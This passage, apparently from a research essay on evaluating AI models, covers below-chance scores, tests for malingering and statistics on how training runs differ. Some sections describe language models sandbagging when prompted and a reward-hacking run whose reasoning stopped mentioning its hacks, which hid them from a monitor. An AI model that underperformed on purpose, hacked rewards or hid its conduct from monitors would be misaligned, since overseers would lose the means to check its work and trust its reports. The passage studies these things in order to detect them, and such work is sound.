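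The share is also biased, because small models put some probability on incorrect solutions that never appeared in training. The fall to 38.7% therefore doesn't show that the model came to prefer errors. In a larger model with 86 million parameters, trained on random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0%, so that model did prefer correct solutions. Its pair accuracy was 87.4%, which overstated the preference about fourfold, because it was 37 points above chance while the share was only 9 points above.

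## What does it mean when a group is almost entirely wrong?

A policy that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right. Like a policy that gets 90% right, one that gets only 10% right must have information about the answers. If all its answers were reversed, it would score 90%.

We can measure this information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Suppose "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and the policy has the same accuracy $a$ in both cases. Each of its answers then provides

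$$I(a) = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits about the correct answer. Swapping $a$ and $1-a$ leaves the formula unchanged, so accuracies of 10% and 90% both provide 0.53 bits, while 50% provides none. If a policy is 90% accurate on one type of prompt and 10% accurate on another, its average is the same as a guesser's. Its answers are still informative to anyone who knows which type of prompt each one came from.

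### How unlikely is a very low score?

A low score on a short test might just be bad luck. If a policy guesses independently on $n$ questions with $c$ options each, the probability that it gets $k$ or fewer right is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{n-i}$$

For 10 or fewer right out of 100 two-option questions, this is about $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, so we can rule out guessing.

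With four options, a score of 15 out of 100 is much weaker evidence. A guesser averages 25 and scores 15 or lower about 1.1% of the time. If 50 groups are all guessing, there is a 43% chance that at least one will score that low.

Reversing a policy's answers also stops working, because ruling out a wrong answer leaves three other options. If a policy has 15% accuracy, someone who rejects its answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right 28% of the time. Even if the policy were never right, they would be right only a third of the time.

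A low score is also weaker evidence that a policy can identify the right answer when there are more options. If there are only two, a policy that can identify the wrong one can also identify the right one. But if there are ten, a policy that always picks out one absurd option and chooses it will score 0%, even if it can't tell which of the other nine is right.

The binomial calculation rules out independent guessing but not ignorance. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer can score close to 0% on a test where the other answer is always correct, as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did when tested only on prime numbers. The calculation also fails if the evaluator picked the questions because the policy got them wrong.

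### Tests for feigned impairment

Psychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who are faking an impairment. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set in every one of more than ten trials. Someone who was guessing would get ten in a row wrong about 0.1% of the time. With ten sets per trial instead of two, a guesser would miss the most valuable set ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

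This is a forced-choice test, meaning the person has to choose one of the options even if they say they don't know. Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021) give the standard interpretation in the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's consensus statement on validity assessment. They take a score significantly below chance as a sign of "willful avoidance of the correct response". They also object to calling such a result poor effort, since avoiding the right answers takes effort.

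In laboratory studies, the test detects only 40–60% of people who are feigning and correctly clears about 95% of those who are not, according to Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. A 5% error rate can matter a great deal when feigning is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are feigning. A test that catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 50 feigners and 45 people with real impairments. An evaluator of language models can reduce such false positives by asking more questions and using a stricter threshold.

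Many feigners escape detection because they guess how the test works. About 40% choose wrong answers, but 45–50% deliberately mix right and wrong ones to score near chance. Orthey and colleagues studied 73 people who used the second strategy while pretending to be red-green colour-blind. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers barely distinguished them from simulated guessers. The order of the answers was more helpful, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. If we pick one feigner and one guesser at random, the feigner scores as more suspicious on this measure 69% of the time.

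Chance can also be the wrong standard for judging whether an impairment is real. *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"* (Erdodi, 2023) examined 470 patients' scores on two memory tests. Nobody scored below chance, and all 40 patients with dementia scored above it. The only patients who scored at chance had failed at least two other tests of whether their performance was genuine. On tests this easy, a score near chance is already suspicious, and a score above it doesn't rule out feigning. How often people score below chance also depends on the test. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment and found that below-chance scores were more common on sections that seemed harder.

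### Language models told to do badly

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the same approach on three small language models, using ten-option questions in four subjects. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below the 10% chance level in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction.

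Those two models did fall below chance when Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy in economics was 2.4%, compared with 54.6% under ordinary instructions. Accuracy that low is strong evidence that Qwen wasn't guessing, but its answers were little use for finding the right ones. Someone who ruled out Qwen's choice and guessed among the other nine options would be right 10.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

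The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to underperform, but mostly by favouring certain letters. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that the right answer moved to a different letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. An evaluator who saw only the questions with the answer at A might conclude that Llama recognised the right answers and avoided them.

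Llama's letter preference was only a tendency. It gave the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for judging that a model chooses by position. But the overall distribution of letters barely changed, so the content of the options mainly affected which questions Llama answered with E.

### Finding the cause

Near-total error has at least six possible causes, and the score alone doesn't separate them.

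| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed or shifted answers | Table of answers given against correct answers | Each correct answer usually goes with the same wrong one |
| Refusal | Free-form answers, and a prompt that elicits the other behaviour | The model declines, but answers correctly under the other prompt |
| One constant answer | Balanced classes and shuffled options | Accuracy depends on which answer or position is correct |
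| Failure to use the required format | Free-form answers, graded by meaning | Answers are sensible but don't fit the format |
| A rule that holds elsewhere | Questions on which the rule gives the right answer, and a prompt without the cue | Accuracy is high on those questions or recovers without the cue |
| Ignorance of a misleading question | Free-form questions about the underlying facts | The model gets the facts wrong too |

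A good place to start is a table comparing the policy's answers with the correct ones, because two policies with the same score can have very different tables. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the correct answer is "yes" on 10 of them and "no" on 90. A policy that always answers "yes" scores 10%, and so does one that works out the correct answer 90% of the time but always gives the opposite of the answer it reaches.

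| Policy | "Yes" answers when "yes" is correct | "Yes" answers when "no" is correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |
| Reversed | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 10% |

The first policy always answers "yes", while the second answers "yes" far less often when it is correct than when it is wrong. With balanced classes, the first policy's accuracy rises to 50% and the second's stays at 10%, so even the overall score distinguishes them.

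Refusals and badly formatted answers need separate treatment, because the model hasn't chosen any of the options. If a share $v$ of its answers are valid choices, and a share $a$ of those are correct, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = v \times a$$

A model that guesses among four options but gives a valid answer only 4% of the time will score 1%. Under the binomial calculation, this score would wrongly appear to be overwhelming evidence against guessing. Among the valid answers, the model's accuracy is 25%, as expected from guessing.

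The last two causes in the list can be hard to tell apart. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, but most people would say the opposite because Los Angeles is near the Pacific coast. A policy that assumes coastal cities are always further west would get a whole test of such questions wrong. An evaluator could ask it for each city's longitude. If it gives the right figures, it knew the facts but relied on a bad rule. Otherwise, it may not know where the cities are. Reversing its answers would give a perfect score on this test, but only because someone chose the questions to be misleading. Reversal would make its answers to ordinary questions about the same coast worse.

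### Shifted letters and missing formats

In the version of the Alice-and-Bob experiment without refusals, the trained model tended to give the letter after the correct one on B questions and scored 15%. Barzdukas and colleagues tested each run on 100 questions per label, so a typical run got about 15 right, which alone is only modest evidence that the model wasn't guessing.

A table of answers would be far stronger evidence. The model was right on 65% of A questions. If it identified the correct option equally often on B questions but then chose the next letter, about 65 of its 100 answers would be the letter after the correct one. A guesser would do that with a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. Even an evaluator who tried all 24 ways to match four letters with four letters would be very unlikely to find such a strong pattern by chance.

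Moving every answer back one letter would restore accuracy to about 65%. These errors therefore contain as much information as the model's correct answers on A, even though there are four options. The model's output has to depend on which option is right, though the model doesn't have to work out the right answer as a separate step. If an evaluator shuffled the options, its answers would move with the correct one, unlike those of a model that always chooses the same letter.

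When Alice and Bob refuse instead, the table contains only zeros, so the evaluator has to elicit the other behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues did this after the first stage of training by writing the start of the answer, "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", and letting the model continue. In the version without labels, the model got 72.9% of the ARC-Easy questions right when it continued as Alice. Using the same opening after reinforcement learning, when the model's ordinary accuracy had fallen to 0%, would test whether it could still answer them. If it couldn't, the knowledge might be gone, or the evaluator might need a different prompt.

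In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some runs scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not give answers in the required format. Guessing could not plausibly produce such a score over hundreds of four-option questions, so someone relying on the forced-choice argument might wrongly conclude that these runs knew the answers and avoided them. The runs in the higher cluster consistently gave valid answers, and those above 25% had also recovered some knowledge of the subjects.

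An evaluator could test the low-scoring runs for hidden knowledge by taking the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as each run's answer. This produces a choice even when the model would normally write something else. A score around 25% would suggest that the run had no usable knowledge of the questions or couldn't connect its knowledge to the letters, and free-form questions could help distinguish the two. A score well above 25% would mean that the format had hidden real knowledge, while a score well below it would be a reason to look for a shifted or reversed rule.

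### Is the error intended?

None of these checks can establish that a model intends to be wrong. Even with people, psychologists treat intent and motive as further questions. Malingering means feigning or exaggerating symptoms for an external reward, such as money or avoiding prosecution. Sweet and colleagues support a conclusion of malingering when someone has such an incentive and scores significantly below chance, but they warn against treating every invalid result as malingering. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* likewise treats motive as a question to assess once feigning is established, since some people feign illness to receive medical care. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* leaves the final decision about deliberate exaggeration to the court in cases involving that disorder, whose symptoms are involuntary.

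A below-chance score doesn't prove that a language model is deliberately avoiding correct answers. Cacioli notes that the model could also be following an instruction or exploiting patterns in the options, or the score could result from the method used to select its output. Qwen got almost every economics question wrong because it was prompted to choose unlikely answers. The Alice-and-Bob model shifted its letters because researchers had trained it on examples with shifted letters. A model trying to hide its ability could produce the same answers as either of them.

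An evaluator could test whether the errors depend on incentives, for example by telling the model in some prompts that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use. If the model got the questions wrong only in those prompts, that would be good evidence that this information affected its answers. The model might be trying to avoid the restrictions, or it might have learned from its training text that an AI in that situation gives wrong answers.

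## How should an evaluator check the distribution of behaviour?

An evaluator has to notice that a group of runs is failing before investigating why. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to recognise made-up answers to questions, changing only the random seed. The average score was 88.4%, but almost no run scored near it. Most reached about 97%, while 12 fell below 70%, several of them close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who installed a model from a failed run might never find out, because they could mistake its failure to flag made-up answers for a sign that there were none.

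Developers rarely publish the numbers that would reveal such failures. Choi and colleagues read the descriptions of 296 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Three included results from more than one training run, and none included the share of runs that failed.

To catch failures like these, an evaluator should set the groupings before training, record every unit separately, test each unit repeatedly and plot all the results before summarising them.

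### Before the first run

The plan should specify the number of runs, the groups to compare and the score below which a run counts as a failure. Choi and colleagues fix the number of runs and the failure threshold in advance, because someone who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can pick one that gives the result they want. In the same set of runs, one of their recipes for the model DeBERTa-v3-base met their standard of reliability with a threshold of 60% but not with one of 70%.

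An evaluator should group results by things that training can't affect, such as a prompt's label, its format or whether its hint is right. Sorting units by their scores can produce groups that differ only by chance. The evaluator should also plan to check combinations, such as run and prompt type, since a split can be hidden when results are grouped by only one of them.

Researchers sometimes have to separate failed runs from successful ones before they study something else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which examines how easily people can interpret a language model's internal workings, reports eight runs that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The study lists all eight runs and separates them by perplexity before calculating their interpretability.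 This separation matters because a broken model can look misleadingly easy to interpret.

### Recording behaviour as well as scores

Runs with similar scores can behave very differently. Chadha (2026), in *A Score Is Not a Policy*, trained a small puzzle-solving network in which one part sets a plan and can later replace it. Three runs had accuracies of 46.7%, 48.6% and 47.5%. The first replaced its plan as early as possible on 99% of puzzles, the second varied its timing widely, and the third kept its original plan on 79% of puzzles. Chadha added the last two runs after seeing the first, but committed beforehand to reporting them whatever they showed.

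An evaluator can also measure disagreement between runs directly. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

Here $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ is the set of probabilities that run $i$'s policy gives to each action in situation $s$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. The formula averages over pairs of runs and over the situations that the trained policies encounter. A recipe whose policies all ignore the situation and do the same thing would have no disagreement, so Hussing and colleagues pair the measure with reward.

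This measure is also an average, so it can hide an unusual run. If 19 of 20 runs behave identically and one differs, only 19 of the 190 pairs disagree, so the average is a tenth of the difference between the odd run and the others. A table of the disagreement between every pair would show the odd run.

### Repeated tests and plots

For a language model, repeated testing means sampling several answers to each question. The temperature must be above 0, because otherwise the answers are nearly always the same and every question looks either always solved or never solved.

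Repeated training runs should vary everything that would vary if someone trained the model again, not only the random seed. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied an AI agent that operates websites from screenshots. They trained it to click a filter for remote jobs, which it almost never did beforehand. When each run used a fresh batch of training data, in 3 of 10 runs the trained agent still clicked the filter less than 10% of the time. When the runs drew different samples from a single batch, none of 24 did. On this task, the choice of training data accounted for 48% of the variance between results and the seed for no more than 10%.

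The most useful plots are simple. One shows every run as a separate line over training, with the average drawn on top. Another is a histogram of each question's success rate. If a model had a 50% chance on every question and answered each ten times, about 66% of the questions would have four, five or six correct answers, and only 0.2% would have none or ten. Tall columns at both ends would mean the model's chance of success differs greatly between questions. Drawing the histogram again at later checkpoints shows whether success rates are moving towards 0% and 100% during training.

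### Is the spread larger than chance?

Even identical policies get different scores on a limited test. If every unit has the same success rate $p$, and each makes $n$ independent attempts, the standard deviation of the observed rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose four runs answer 100 questions each and get 58, 49, 55 and 50 right. Another four get 98, 97, 9 and 8 right. Both sets average 53%, so the formula gives an expected standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone. The observed standard deviation is 4 points in the first set and 51 in the second, so chance easily explains the differences between runs in the first set but not in the second.

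To turn this comparison into a test, let $x_i$ be the number of successes for unit $i$ and $\hat p$ the average success rate. The statistic

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - n\hat p)^2}{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

is about 2.2 for the similar runs and 318 for the others. With four runs, chance alone produces a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time.

The formula overstates the noise between runs when all runs answer the same questions and some are much easier than others. If half the questions have a success rate of 95% and half have 15%, the true spread on 100 questions is 3 points, but the formula gives 5, so the test may miss small differences. The formula understates the noise when questions are related. For example, a run that misreads one passage may get all ten questions about it wrong, which makes runs look more different than they are.

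Short tests can reveal only very wide splits. With ten attempts per run and an average of 50%, binomial variation alone gives a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across runs. A large $X^2$ also doesn't prove that there are two groups, because runs scattered evenly between 10% and 90% would give a large value too.

### One broad group or two separate ones?

The beta-binomial model describes units that differ without assuming separate groups. It assumes that their success rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average is $m = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the amount of polarisation is

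$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1} = \frac{\text{variance between units}}{m(1-m)}$$

This is the variance between units as a fraction of its upper limit, and runs from 0 for identical units to 1 for complete polarisation. If half the units are at 98% and half are at 8%, $\rho = 0.81$ and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both near 0.1. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both below 1, the curve is U-shaped. A developer could plot $\rho$ beside the average at every checkpoint as an early sign of polarisation.

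However, a beta distribution can't have two peaks strictly between 0% and 100%. If half the units have a success rate of 70% and half have 30%, the matching curve has $\alpha = \beta \approx 2.6$ and a single peak at 50%, where there are no units.

With few runs, estimates of spread are very rough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a model trained to reason in Greek, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 3.0 and 8.0. Both intervals assume that the scores come from a single normal distribution, which is doubtful when one of the three runs scored about 8 points below the other two.

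Hartigan's dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, without assuming a particular shape. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of units at or below each score. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve of that form. The test then calculates how often samples of the same size from a flat distribution would have a dip at least as large.

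The dip test has little power with few runs. For the runs that learned to click the job filter, Sahu and Pandey obtained a p-value of 0.38 with five seeds and 0.07 with ten. They count the 0.07 as a rejection of a single peak, though it is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 0.38 is not evidence of a single group, since five runs can hardly produce a convincing result. The test can also miss a small second group, because that group changes the cumulative curve only by its share of the runs. If each run had only ten attempts, many runs would tie, and the ties could look like extra peaks.

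Another approach is to fit one group and then two, and compare the fits with a penalty for complexity. The most common penalised score is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln N - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $N$ is the number of units and $L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. On the same ten runs, Sahu and Pandey's two-group model won by 13 points, which statisticians usually regard as strong evidence. It put 40% of the runs in a group around 9% and the rest around 80%.

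Such a result from ten runs can mislead for several reasons. The BIC penalty is an approximation for large samples. One bell curve can also become extremely narrow and fit a few nearly identical scores almost perfectly. And two bell curves can beat one just because the scores pile up near 0% or 100%, where a single bell curve fits badly. When each unit has a count of successes, a mixture of two binomials should have to beat the beta-binomial model, not just a single binomial, because any excess spread is enough to beat a single binomial.

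The best way to confirm that the groups are real is to collect new data. The evaluator sets the boundary between groups using one set of results, then tests the same runs on new questions to see whether each run stays in its group. Training new runs shows whether the groups reappear in similar proportions. In an earlier draft of their paper, Sahu and Pandey claimed that training could not teach the agent to click the filter, after a result of 0 out of 14. They withdrew the claim after five new runs had success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% on the test screens.

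### How many runs are enough?

If a share $g$ of all runs belongs to a group, the chance that $N$ independent runs include none of it is $(1-g)^N$. To make this chance no greater than $\delta$, an evaluator needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-g)}$$

| Group's share of runs | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs needed for a miss chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
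| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs needed to see one member of the group. One odd run could be an accident, such as a hardware fault, so an evaluator may want to see at least two. For a group that makes up 20% of runs, seeing two takes 22 runs instead of 14.

Estimating the group's size takes many more runs than showing that it exists. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Sumit and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that their three to six runs per condition establish that training sometimes collapses, but not how often.

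The formula also gives the number of failure-free runs a developer needs before promising a low failure rate. Choi and colleagues calculate that 22 failure-free runs are enough to claim with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%. Claiming at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 failure-free runs, and claiming at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459. After five failure-free runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 37% at the 90% confidence level.

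A developer who sees a failure shouldn't keep adding runs until the results look acceptable, because each new look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Choi and colleagues recommend planning any extra looks beforehand and dividing the permitted error between them.

Comparing two training methods requires a different calculation. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ needs about

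$$N \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each. With a standard deviation of 30 points and a difference of 18 points, this gives 44, close to the 46 that Sahu and Pandey calculated. They also estimate that, with so much variation, comparing one run of each method would get the direction of a 7.7-point improvement wrong between 33% and 44% of the time.

### Choosing a summary

Only after plotting the results can an evaluator tell which summary will describe them fairly. Suppose eight runs score 95% and two score 5%.

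| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 77% |
| Median | 95% |
| Interquartile mean | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 5% |
| Share of runs below 70% | 20% |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for reinforcement learning in 2021 because a few extreme scores can distort an ordinary mean. This works well when those scores are flukes, but here it removes both failed runs. When the failing group is larger, the interquartile mean can fall between the groups, as the ordinary mean does. In Sahu and Pandey's ten runs it was 56%, although the groups were centred near 9% and 80%. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs above each score, which would make the failures visible in both cases.

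Choi and colleagues tested how well different summaries identify reliable recipes. They ran 36 recipes 59 times each and defined a failure as a score below 70%. They counted a mistake when a rule approved a recipe and more than 10% of that recipe's held-out runs failed. For the last column of the table, they applied each rule to 29 runs of a recipe and checked it on the other 30.

| Approve a recipe if | Approved from 5 runs | Approved from 59 runs | Mistaken approvals |
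|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at least 70% | 27 | 27 | 48.0% |
| Median is at least 70% | 27 | 27 | 48.3% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations is at least 70% | 16 | 11 | 4.3% |
| Observed failure rate is at most 10% | 19 | 12 | 8.9% |
| Upper confidence limit on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean worked well with 29 runs. But more recipes passed with five runs than with 59, because five runs often include no failures and so have a small standard deviation. The confidence limit avoids this problem because it is always high when there are few runs. But a recipe that really fails 5% of the time would pass the confidence-limit test only about four times in ten, even with 59 runs.

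When the units are questions or prompt types, other summaries are more useful, but most of them look alarming even when nothing is wrong. One example is the worst-group score, which is the lowest average among a set of groups. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups of 50 questions, the lowest observed score will be about 71% on average. A worst-group score therefore needs a comparison with the lowest score expected from sampling noise alone, or a second test of the lowest-scoring group.

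An evaluator can also report the share of units that moved against the average, such as questions that got worse while overall accuracy rose. This directly measures how common opposed changes are, but chance alone can make the share large. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly both before and after training, and answers each one ten times each time it is tested, about 41% of the questions will appear to get worse. A table of problems gained and lost has the same weakness.

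Success on every attempt is a stricter measure, which suits tasks where a single failure is serious. If a question's success rate is $x$, the chance of $k$ successes in a row is $x^k$, and the measure is the average of $x^k$ over all questions. It is lower than ordinary accuracy even when every question has the same success rate, so a gap between the two doesn't prove that there are groups.

### Two cases from 2026

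*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used this kind of measure to test leading models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family.

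The size of this drop indicates how the errors are distributed. If the stricter measure covers four attempts at each of four variants, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would do that for only 61% of families. An average of 85.8% would therefore mean that the models get most families right every time and that their errors are concentrated in the rest. Sorting the errors by type also showed that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

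The figures probably overstate how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

The other case concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent. A developer who monitored only those words would probably conclude that the model was hacking much less.

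Google also found that features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we assume that the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, we can estimate from these figures how each group changed. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 were open and 112 were silent. By the end there would be 1,260, about 801 open and 459 silent. Open hacks would have fallen by about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. The 61% fall in the wording would then be much larger than even the fall in open hacking.

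In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change, although comparing two runs can't show how much such results vary.

### When the average is enough

The average is the natural way to check whether the training program works, because training is meant to increase it. It is also the right number for anyone who will use a system many times on questions like those in the test, provided that all errors are about equally serious. For example, a company that sorts a million documents a month and pays the same amount to correct each mistake can calculate its expected correction bill from average accuracy alone.

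Estimating an average usually takes fewer runs than describing the whole distribution. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, four runs can estimate the mean to within about 5 points, while showing that fewer than 5% of runs fail takes at least 59 runs. But this difference depends on the runs being similar. If 80% of runs score 95% and the rest score 5%, the standard deviation is 36 points, and estimating the mean to within 5 points takes about 200 runs.

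Looking for groups also produces false discoveries. An evaluator who compares two equally good models on 20 independent subgroups, and accepts any difference with a p-value below 0.05, has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. The risk grows quickly when the evaluator can combine features. Twenty yes-or-no features of a question define 40 subgroups, and pairs of those features define another 760. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting only the average, or by naming a few groups beforehand, dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, and treating any other difference as a hypothesis to test on fresh data.

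The average is enough when the spread between units is close to the binomial spread, or when the user's losses add up over many varied uses. An evaluator also needs the distribution when a customer will receive one model from one run, when the same people will repeatedly meet the conditions in which the model fails, or when the groups differ in behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

### When only one large run is affordable

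Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a full training run, let alone 14 times. A single run can't show how much runs vary. A confidence interval calculated from that run's test results covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Developers should say so when they publish one.

The developer can still check every other level of averaging. They can use saved checkpoints to plot a separate accuracy curve for each type of prompt, and sample repeated answers to see whether success rates are moving towards 0% and 100%. Changing the labels, hints or format can expose behaviour that the ordinary test never triggers. These checks take far less compute than training another model, and they apply to the model that people will use. If the developer never retrains it, users have little reason to care what other runs would have produced.

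A developer can get some idea of the missing variation with less compute by training many small models with the same recipe, or by repeating only the last stage of training from a saved checkpoint, with new data samples as well as new seeds. Neither method is a full substitute, because small models sometimes split into groups that behave differently on tasks that larger ones learn reliably, and repeating the last stage can't reveal differences that arise earlier.

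A training recipe may also be reliable on one dataset and unreliable on another. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a recipe for BERT-base had no failures in 59 runs when the model learned to detect made-up answers to questions. The same recipe failed in 20 of 29 runs when the model learned to detect made-up statements in dialogue. A developer who retrains a model on each customer's data would need to check the runs for each dataset.
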